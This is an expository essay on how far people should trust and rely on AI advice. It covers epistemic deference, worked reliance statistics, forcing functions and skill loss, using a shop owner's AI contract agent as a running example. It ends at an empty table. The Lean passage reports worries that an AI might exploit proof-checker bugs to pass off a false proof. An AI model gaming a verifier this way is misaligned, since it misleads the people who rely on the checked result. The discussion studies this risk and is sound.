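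The other way to improve the result is to make faults easier to see. Approval probably works well for a short email, because the sender knows what they meant to say and can judge it in a few seconds. It works badly when the approval request leaves out the important part, as a one-line summary of the packaging contract would. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that agents show which requirements nobody has tested. Mittal and colleagues suggest previewing the work before it starts and providing evidence such as screenshots, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's own report. Neither group tested its suggestions.

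When the agent asks for approval also matters. The shop's agent asks after it has rejected the other suppliers, so the owner sees one contract that is ready to sign, and refusing it means starting again. If the agent instead showed the owner the price, length and renewal terms of three offers before choosing, the owner would still make only one decision, but it would be which contract to accept.

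## How much weight an AI's answer deserves

Suppose the agent shows the shop owner three offers and says one is clearly the best, but the owner had been leaning toward another. How much the agent's answer should sway the owner is a separate question from how people actually react to AI output. It belongs to *epistemology*, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in basing beliefs on AI output at all, given that many systems are *opaque*, meaning that people can't follow how they get from a question to an answer.

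### Reading, testimony, advice or authority

The owner could take the answer in four ways, and each would require something different of the AI.

| Taken as | What the user does | What this requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An instrument reading | Infers a fact from it, as from a kitchen scale | A known error rate in the conditions of use |
| Testimony | Believes it on the speaker's word | A speaker who can assert things and answer for them |
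| Advice | Weighs it with other reasons | Some reliability, and a rough idea of how much |
| Authority | Lets it replace their own reasons | A much better position than the user's on this kind of question, which the user correctly recognizes |

A language model fits the first two descriptions awkwardly. A scale measures one thing within a range its maker has tested, whereas a chatbot answers questions about almost anything. Its sentences look like testimony, but the standard view in epistemology is that only humans can testify. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss a compromise called *quasi-testimony*, which holds that devices can testify under some conditions but does not treat them as people.

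In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) starts from the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority. On this definition, an authority is someone a person rightly believes to be able and prepared to help them reach the truth in some domain, because the authority is in a substantially better position there. Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons. Lange replies that these theories must be wrong because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. This argument is a little hasty, since a defender of the theories could say that people are just using AI as a very good instrument.

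Others take positions in between. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that "scientific instrument" and "expert" may not be mutually exclusive categories for AI. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini hold that AI cannot be an expert and can have only weak authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. The last column of the table matters more to the owner than the label. An owner who knows how often the agent is right about such offers can give its answer a sensible weight without settling whether it testifies.

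### The argument for deference

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons instead of joining them on the scale. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. Lange calls the version for AI *preemptionism* and sets out the *track-record argument* for it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The user wants true beliefs about some question.
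2. The AI is right more often than the user on questions of this kind.
3. The user can tell that this is so.
4. If users let their own reasons count, they will sometimes depart from the AI's answer, and those departures will be wrong more often than right.
5. So users should let the AI's answer replace their own reasons.

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a track record applies only to the model and tools that produced it, and it has to come from questions like the one at hand.

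The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which doesn't follow from the second. Someone who rejects a better judge's advice at random will lose accuracy. But an owner who rejects the agent's advice only when they have information the agent lacks, such as that the lease ends in the spring, could be right nearly every time, even if the agent is much better at comparing contracts on average.

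### The total-evidence view

Lange defends the alternative, on which an AI's answer is a *contributory reason*: it counts, often heavily, alongside everything else the user knows. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area where someone has tested the AI.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, as when an agent keeps favoring whichever supplier replies first.
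- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, Lange says, the user should defer. Lange's view is therefore closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. A preemptionist can accept the first two conditions, because in those situations the AI may not be more reliable than the user. The disagreement is about the lease, which a preemptionist would have the owner set aside.

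The rule is also slightly at odds with the idea of weighing everything. It tells an owner who has only a hunch that the agent is wrong to defer, because hunches aren't on the list. But if the owner's hunches are right more often than chance, they are evidence and should at least make the owner less confident in the agent's answer.

### What a disagreement is worth

Suppose a person and an AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a supplier will deliver before Christmas. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. The person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent.

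| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Person wrong** | 27 | 3 |

They agree on 66 questions, where both are right or both are wrong. The AI is right on 63 of these (about 95%). They disagree on 34, and the AI is right on 27 of those (about 79%).

A person who disagrees with the AI does better to check the answer than to overrule the AI. Someone who overruled it at every disagreement would get 70 answers right, and someone who always followed it would get 90. But the 34 disagreements contain seven of the AI's ten errors, so looking up the true answer in only those cases would raise the total from 90 to 97. Checking 34 questions at random would raise it to only about 93.

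Under both the preemptionist and total-evidence views, someone who can't check the AI's answers should always accept them, but the views differ on how confident that person should be. A preemptionist who knows the AI is right 90% of the time is 90% sure of every answer. That confidence is right on average, but it doesn't separate the answers that are more likely to be wrong from the rest. This seems to be the best argument for the total-evidence view, and it applies even to someone who never overrules the AI.

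Overruling the AI makes sense when the person has better evidence about the particular case. Suppose the supplier's driver has told the owner that the van is off the road, and evidence this good is right 97% of the time. The odds that the owner is right are then 97/3 divided by the AI's 90/10, or about 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 78%.

The calculation depends heavily on the AI's errors being independent of the person's. If all ten of the AI's errors fell among the 30 questions that the person got wrong, the AI would be right whenever they disagreed, so checking disagreements would find none of its errors. When they agreed, it would be right only 87.5% of the time. In Fügener and colleagues' experiment with photographs, the errors were between independence and complete overlap, since the AI did worse on the images that people got wrong.

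Independence also fails if the person forms a view after reading the AI's answer. Suppose the person adopts the AI's answer four times out of five and judges independently the rest of the time. The person and the AI now agree on about 93 of the 100 questions, and the AI is right on 91% of those, barely above its usual 90%. Each disagreement is as informative as before, but there are only about seven, containing between one and two of the AI's ten errors. The person may take agreement as confirmation even though it mostly comes from adopting the AI's answer.

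### A proof that nobody has to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

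The even odds in the worked example would be far too generous for a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce such proofs every year and almost all are wrong. Suppose one announced proof in 1,000 is correct, and a judge classifies good and bad proofs correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 proofs, the judge would approve about 100 bad ones and probably the good one, so an approved proof would still have less than a 1% chance of being correct. A check is therefore not much use here unless it almost never accepts a false proof.

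Lean supplied such a check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release, on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

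The first ground needs human judgment. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement is false in Lean because the natural numbers there include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October, OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement says what they mean. The packaging contract had the same weakness, since it met the terms in the owner's instruction.

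Proof checkers can also have faults. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes AI agents as very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. Some people began to worry that an AI would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen one try unless told to. Part of the response was con-leche, a checker that has been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

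Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof about it, under Breitner's supervision, but Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the arrangement is less circular than it sounds. Other checkers accepted the Riemann proof too, so a false proof would have had to get past all of these programs. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the other checkers, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on a full export of the proof.

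Whether the proof is correct therefore hardly depends on Claude's reliability. Anyone who accepts the result relies on the checkers, much as they would on an instrument, and on the testimony of the people who ran them. Mathematicians already relied on one another's testimony, because no researcher can personally verify every result. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck".

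### When the answer key is wrong

Theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean to check most of its calculations. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research problems with answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The same model solved 46 without web search, and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 21 with it. These differences show why a track record has to be tied to a particular model and set of tools.

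Astra's score was at first lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They looked again and consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers were right.

The experts treated disagreement as a reason to check. If they had overruled Astra on their own authority, the errors would have stayed in the answer key. Deferring to Astra would have given them the right answers in this case, but they couldn't have known that. They already knew Astra disagreed when they rechecked their work, so their eventual agreement wasn't independent. It is convincing because they found a mistake in a calculation, which others can find too without trusting the experts or Astra.

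Agreement is also stronger evidence of a correct answer on problems like these than on yes-or-no questions, because two independent mistakes in a long calculation almost never produce the same number, while two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. A match could still mislead if both sides had copied the same faulty formula. Some of the experts had used AI to help with their problems, so not all the matches were fully independent.

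The model failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and the intended answer depended partly on a play on words in the question. Weaker agents made mistakes that an expert would notice, but a user without that expertise would have seen only a number. Two of these agents applied a paper's five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem.

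### Opacity, accountability and understanding

Lange argues that deferring to AI is riskier than deferring to people because AI is opaque. Users can't see which considerations an AI has taken into account and may assume it has already allowed for theirs. With a human expert, users can often reconstruct the reasoning, and they may notice when the expert hesitates or contradicts themselves.

The usual reply is that patients can't follow their doctors' reasoning either, and that trust should depend on a source's reliability, not its transparency. But a track record is a less reliable guide to unfamiliar questions than to questions like those it covers, because someone who doesn't know why a system succeeds can't tell when it will fail. People can sometimes make a result checkable even when the process that produced it was opaque. For example, they can check that a step in the Riemann proof is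 valid without knowing how Claude came up with it.

The second objection is that nobody answers for what an AI says. Koskinen (2023) writes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that philosophers largely accept that collaborative science needs trust and not just reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Sparrow et al. (2025) conclude in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

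This seems too strong as a claim about justification. If a gas detector goes off, people in the building have good reason to leave even if its manufacturer closed years ago. Sparrow et al. could answer that somebody installed the detector and accepted responsibility for it, but people would still have reason to leave if nobody had. Lange makes a similar point about therapy chatbots in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*. On this view, even where trust is inappropriate, a chatbot's output can be a reason whose weight depends on how reliable the chatbot has proved to be.

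Moti Mizrahi has criticized attempts to allow for artificial epistemic authorities, including a 2025 article by Rico Hauswald. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" In philosophy, bullshit is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A system with no such concern could still be right nearly all the time, as a thermometer is.

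Accountability is evidence of reliability when there is little other evidence. A client can expect care from a surveyor who could be sued for a bad report, but an AI faces no such penalty, so its user needs a record of how accurate it has been. Accountability also matters to people harmed by a wrong answer, but that is a separate question from whether the answer was worth believing.

The third objection is about understanding. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing the basis for it may be right but can't explain why, and may gradually lose the skill to notice mistakes. Mathematicians have a similar worry. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's view that an AI can "helicopter" to a proof and skip a journey of discovery that is valuable in itself. A day after the Riemann proof was certified,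 Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had a 265-page draft of a readable account. The draft still reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements that it didn't prove, so people knew the hypothesis was true before they had a full explanation of why.

One reply is that people who defer to an AI about whether something is true can still ask why it is true. Rubinstein, for example, wrote the draft, with help from three AI systems, because there was now a proof to explain. The harm comes when people stop doing the work that builds understanding. Chandra and colleagues think some of their problems would until recently have been suitable first projects for new researchers, but are now suitable only as practice.

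Lange responds to the loss of skill by saying that users must stay competent enough to notice when one of the four conditions applies. That is a good reason to keep the skill, but it doesn't help users do so. An owner who rightly accepts the agent's view of 200 contracts in a row gets very little practice at reading contracts.

### Questions without an answer key

We can say that an AI is right 90% of the time only if somebody knows which of its answers were right. Suppose the owner asks whether to replace a local supplier of ten years with one that is $300 cheaper. The agent can predict prices and delivery times, and the owner can later compare the predictions with what happened. But the owner has no answer key for how much loyalty is worth. Even if such questions have correct answers, people can't score an AI on them without relying on their own judgment, so the second premise of the track-record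 argument has little support. Physics has such questions too. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents lack "taste" in choosing problems, and note that physicists only partly agree about what makes a problem interesting.

A user without an answer key can instead rely on their ability to recognize a good point. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) uses the term *epistemic reach* for what people can assess for themselves once someone has pointed it out. For example, the agent might mention that the local supplier once delivered on a Sunday when the shop ran out of boxes. The owner can confirm that this happened and decide how much it matters, regardless of how reliable the agent is in general.

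Assessing each of an agent's reasons protects the owner against bad ones, but the owner could still be misled by what the agent leaves out. For example, it might give five sound reasons to switch and omit the best reason to stay. Asking the agent for the strongest case against its own recommendation would help, though the same system would be choosing those reasons too.

Disagreement among people is another substitute. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a paper on misinformation, favors open argument among human intermediaries over a system that treats an AI or an expert consensus as the final judge. In the shop, the owner could ask the employee who unloads the deliveries and perhaps another customer of the local supplier. They may not settle the question, but they are likely to raise things that neither the owner nor the agent had considered. Asking three AI models is a weaker test if they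 were trained on much the same text, because they may all leave out the same thing.

An argument's origin can also help people decide whether to spend time on it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that a respected colleague's article deserves more serious attention if the colleague chose the words than if they only approved an AI's text. This is reasonable before reading, when there is little evidence besides the author's care. That care should count for less once a reader can say where the argument succeeds or fails.

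## Critical reflection on AI outputs

*Over-reliance* on AI means accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right. Designers often try to prevent over-reliance by encouraging *critical reflection*, in which users check both the output and their own first judgment against reasons and evidence before acting. For example, a shop owner using AI to choose a contract might check the recommended one for a renewal clause, or ask themselves why another offer had seemed better.

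Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that someone can distrust a bank's advisor and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

### Two measures of reliance

A simple way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this doesn't reveal whether the advice changed anything, since someone who agrees with a right answer may have held that view already. They therefore ask people to decide before and after seeing the advice. They count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, and calculate two shares:

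- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held out.

Suppose the shop owner predicts whether each of 100 orders will arrive on time, and then sees the agent's predictions. In 30 cases the owner is wrong and the agent is right, and in 10 it's the other way around. They agree on the other 60. The software then adds a prompt to reconsider before the owner accepts any of the agent's predictions.

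| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches to right advice (of 30) | 24 (RAIR 0.8) | 15 (RAIR 0.5) |
| Holds out against wrong advice (of 10) | 4 (RSR 0.4) | 8 (RSR 0.8) |
| Net gain in right answers | 24 − 6 = 18 | 15 − 2 = 13 |

With the prompt, the owner resisted wrong advice twice as often but ended up with five fewer right answers. The owner did get better at telling good advice from bad. Without the prompt, the owner switched to the agent's answer in 80% of the cases where the agent was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, a difference of 20 percentage points. With the prompt, the rates were 50% and 20%, a difference of 30 points. Accuracy still fell because the agent was right in three-quarters of the disagreements, so switching less often lost more right answers than it saved. Switching every time would have added 20 right answers compared with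 never switching.

If p is the share of disagreements in which the agent is right, this prompt raises accuracy only when

0.4(1 − p) > 0.3p,

or when p is below about 57%.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. The prompt prevents four cases of the owner being misled, but it also leaves nine mistakes that the agent would have corrected. It is still worthwhile if being misled is more than 2.25 times as bad as an uncorrected mistake. That could easily be true if being misled means signing a bad contract and an uncorrected mistake means missing a small discount.

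Researchers disagree about what counts as *appropriate reliance*. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if a person working with AI does better than either would alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies: ten used the simple count, ten used the two measures above, and two looked at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed people. Under the simple count, an owner who makes the same mistake as the agent counts as over-relying on it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, so rates of over-reliance from different studies often aren't comparable.

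Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment also shows why the two measures have to be read together. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a text classifier much simpler than a language model. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right half the time. RAIR was only 30% and RSR was 72%, which means that people switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time. People were therefore mostly ignoring the classifier, although Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. When the classifier highlighted the words behind its judgment, people switched to right advice in 39% of cases and to wrong advice in 31%, so they became slightly more selective.

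### What physicians do when an AI disagrees

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020) listened to physicians think aloud as they worked with a diagnostic AI. In the main experiment, 47 novices (medical students and physicians with up to a year of clinical experience) judged from a lung scan and several measurements whether a patient had COPD, a chronic lung disease. They were right in 77% of cases without AI advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with incorrect advice.

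The recordings suggest that reflection involves monitoring both oneself and the system, and that people can monitor each by relying on a general belief or by going back to the evidence.

| | Consulting a general belief | Going back to the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Monitoring oneself** | How good am I at this? | Does my diagnosis fit the scan and the measurements? |
| **Monitoring the system** | How good is the system? | Which measurement could have led it to this answer? |

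One participant correctly suspected COPD, then noticed that the system disagreed. She reflected only on whether she or the system was more likely to be right, and changed to the wrong diagnosis without looking at the data again. Others rejected the system's advice just as quickly because they were sure of themselves, which works only when the physician is right.

Comparing reputations is reasonable for someone who can't check the answer. But these participants had more evidence, and several didn't use it. The shop owner does the same when they ask whether the agent is usually good with contracts instead of opening this contract.

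Advice can also shape how people read the evidence. Another participant started from the system's incorrect diagnosis of COPD and then examined the scan. The lungs looked relatively normal at the base, and much less tissue was affected than in the previous patient, but the participant still concluded that the patient had COPD, only less acutely.

Disagreement can prompt people to keep thinking when they would otherwise have stopped. *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence* (Pieper, 2025) cites this research as evidence that AI recommendations can trigger self-reflection by offering an alternative perspective. This works only if people have a view of their own for the AI to disagree with.

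One way to make sure people form their own judgment is to show them the AI's advice later. Jussupow and colleagues had another 21 novices look at the scan and measurements before seeing the advice. More of them ignored the AI when it disagreed with them, as did more of the experienced radiologists in a further sample. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues also found that the timing of advice affected physicians' accuracy and how well their confidence matched that accuracy. Deciding first keeps a person's judgment independent, but it may also make them reluctant to change it.

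The question in the table's last cell is often the hardest to answer, because many diagnostic systems give a result without explaining it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* examined this problem in a field study of radiologists who used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age in three departments of a large American hospital. A radiologist who can't tell why the system disagrees can still recheck the image, but doesn't know where to look.

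### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw & Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. It contrasts this with *cognitive offloading*, where someone hands over a limited step, such as a multiplication, but keeps control of the reasoning.

Three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a box and its lid cost $1.10 together, and the box costs $1 more than the lid. Many people answer that the lid costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running the older model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation.

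In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65%), although half its answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persists even when the advice is wrong and the researchers reward accuracy.

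The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People often reach the tempting answer by themselves, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out such cases, which can't be identified here because participants didn't record an answer before consulting the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people.

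It is also hard to tell surrender from reasonable reliance on the chatbot. Nobody had told participants that it would be wrong half the time, and someone who knew that such systems are usually good at puzzles had grounds to accept its answers. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is not inherently irrational. They also propose that AI is a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, but the experiments don't establish this because they include no comparison with advice from another person.

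Their third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%). Unlike the owner in the worked example, they improved on both measures. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so it's unclear which had the larger effect.

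An imperfect advisor can still raise accuracy on average. If people get a share A of cases right alone, R with right advice and W with wrong advice, having the advice helps once the AI's own accuracy exceeds

(A − W) / (R − W).

| Participants | Alone (A) | Right advice (R) | Wrong advice (W) | AI accuracy needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice physicians | 77% | 90% | 55% | 61% |
| Puzzle solvers, first experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% | 36% |
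| Puzzle solvers, third experiment, control group | 42% | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| Puzzle solvers, third experiment, with payments and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% | 53% |

In the first experiment and in the control group of the third, people did somewhat better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. People who received payments and feedback did no better with it, solving 63% of the puzzles with the chatbot available and 64% without it. The low figures in the table's last column are partly due to the puzzles, since bad advice does less damage when it matches a mistake people would have made anyway. The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to a better or worse AI. Jussupow and colleagues make that assumption when they estimate that novices would be right about 87% of the time with a system that is right 90% of the time. That is ten points better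 than the novices did alone but still worse than the system.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts people to make them think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking, waiting 30 seconds, or making their own choice. The analysis covered 199 people.

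When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion from the start followed it 64% of the time. The forcing functions reduced this to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it in 49% of the same cases, so even with the forcing functions, a wrong suggestion made people much less likely to choose correctly.

Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with the forcing functions (57%) as without them (56%). Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. People who had them resisted wrong suggestions better, but they also seem to have rejected more right ones, much as in the worked example. Both groups did better than people without AI (42%) and worse than the AI alone.

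When the AI's suggestions were wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs also mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. If a company lets users choose, they may therefore turn off the feature that protects them, and the users who most need it may gain little from it.

Agents often show a plan before they start working, so people can start reflecting earlier. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. One group got a prompt asking them to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second got a prompt asking what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group got both prompts, and a fourth got neither.

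According to the abstract, the prompt about assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. In the results, over-reliance was significantly lower with this prompt than with the "what if" prompt, but not significantly lower than with no prompt. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, even though the group that received it had the highest rate of over-reliance. Using both prompts brought no clear benefit.

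A statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks contradicts the raw results. In the model, the odds of an accurate review with the prompt about assumptions are less than half the odds with no prompt. The order of all four groups is the exact reverse of their order in the raw results, and accuracy is higher on tasks with errors, where raw accuracy was lower. This would happen if the model had mistakenly been set up to predict inaccurate reviews. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence about whether either prompt is better than none.

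A question about assumptions could still help the shop. If the agent's plan includes "choose the supplier with the lowest first-year price", that step relies on the assumption that later years don't matter. An owner who noticed this would probably ask about renewal.

Explanations demand less of people than forcing functions do, but people can accept explanations uncritically too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People rejected wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while people who used the underlying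 evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, and wary people may be more likely to look for evidence. Even so, showing the owner the renewal clause seems safer than showing the agent's explanation of why the contract is suitable.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when it would improve the decision. Jussupow and colleagues summarize earlier research in which many people rejected a system's advice once they realized the system was imperfect. People who saw themselves as experts also tended to reject it, whereas inexperienced people often overestimated systems compared with human advisors.

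Under-reliance can come from overconfidence as well as from aversion to algorithms. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) identifies an illusion of competence as an obstacle to appropriate reliance. The people who ignored the hotel-review classifier might have ignored a stranger's advice just as often. To isolate aversion to algorithms, researchers would have to give people the same advice and vary only whether it seems to come from a person or a machine.

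Shaw and Nave's third experiment is some evidence against the idea that seeing an AI fail puts people off it altogether. Participants who got immediate feedback could discover that the chatbot had misled them. If this had made them averse to it, they should have accepted fewer of its right answers, but they accepted more. The payments may have hidden some aversion by making people want all the help they could get. The answer to a puzzle is also easy to check once it has been explained, so people could reject a bad answer without rejecting the chatbot.

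The way to correct misplaced reliance on AI depends on its cause. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance. This might help someone who is wary of software, but an overconfident user probably needs to see a record of their own mistakes instead.

### Losing the skill to judge

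Regular use of AI can affect people's ability to do the work themselves. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems and how much they learned and remembered. It reports that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines greatly improved efficiency without reducing what students retained. Its explanation is that those tools took over a step and left the reasoning to the student, while generative AI can do the reasoning too. The size of the effect varied with age and supervision, which fits this explanation, but the pattern is only indirect evidence of how students were thinking.

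Those students were failing to build a skill, but experienced people can also lose one they already have. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń et al. suggesting that physicians who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies could become worse at diagnosing without it.

Neither result directly measures the ability to judge an AI's output. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so someone who could no longer draft a supply contract might still recognize a bad clause. In other tasks, checking and doing the work require nearly the same ability. A physician who can no longer spot a growth unaided is unlikely to notice that the AI missed one, because nothing on the screen marks it. The loss of skill therefore matters most where an AI's typical mistake is to leave something out.

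People may also become less watchful when a system usually performs well, even if their skills remain intact. Jussupow and colleagues describe earlier findings of this loss of vigilance. In older studies of mammograms, experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

### Should users always reflect?

Reflection can make a user's decisions worse, as the worked example shows, and this becomes more likely as models improve. Suppose the owner is right 70% of the time and the agent's errors are independent of the owner's. A prompt with the same effects as the one in the example would then help only if the agent were right less than about 76% of the time. Above that accuracy, which is only modestly better than the owner's, general encouragement to be skeptical does more harm than good, unless being misled has especially serious consequences.

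When an AI is very accurate, ignoring it is often the more serious mistake. If Shaw and Nave's first group had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles. Much of the shortfall would have come from puzzles on which they never consulted the chatbot.

This argument applies to reflection that makes people more reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong. Reflection that brings in new evidence can improve both measures. If the owner switched to right advice in 27 of 30 cases and rejected wrong advice in 6 of 10, the net gain would be 27 − 4 = 23, more than from always following the agent. Shaw and Nave's participants improved on both measures when they received payments and immediate feedback. The owner seldom gets such quick feedback on a contract, but can often find evidence by reading a clause or calling a supplier.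 Knowledge that the agent lacks, such as when the lease ends, also stays useful as models improve.

Reflection also takes time. Suppose a check takes two minutes, the owner values their time at $30 an hour, and the owner catches 40% of the agent's errors. If one answer in 20 is wrong, the owner catches one error in every 50 checks. Each check costs $1, so checking pays only if an error would cost more than $50. If the agent improves until one answer in 200 is wrong, that threshold rises to $500. An owner with a better agent should therefore check fewer decisions, focusing on those where an error would be expensive. The calculation leaves out the chance that the owner will reject a right answer, which would raise both thresholds.

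Checking fewer decisions gives the owner less practice, so it may be worth judging a few ordinary cases even when no single case justifies the time. The owner could choose one contract in 20 at random, write down a decision before seeing the agent's, and investigate any disagreement. This would keep the skill in use and produce a record of the owner's decisions before and after seeing the agent's, which Schemmer and colleagues' measures require. After enough contracts, the owner would have some idea of which kinds of disagreement they tend to be right about.

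## Moral responsibility for what a delegate does

An owner who checks only the contracts that seem to need it will sometimes miss a bad one. Suppose the packaging contract has renewed, and the shop owes another $1,400 for boxes it doesn't need. People who ask who is responsible for this may mean different things.

### Four kinds of responsibility

*Causal responsibility* is having helped bring something about, with or without fault. *Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a position, such as a bookkeeper's duty to keep the accounts in order. *Culpability*, or blameworthiness, is deserving blame for a wrong that one has no good excuse for. *Accountability* is owing others an explanation of what one did and why.

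| | Shop owner | Company that made the agent | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
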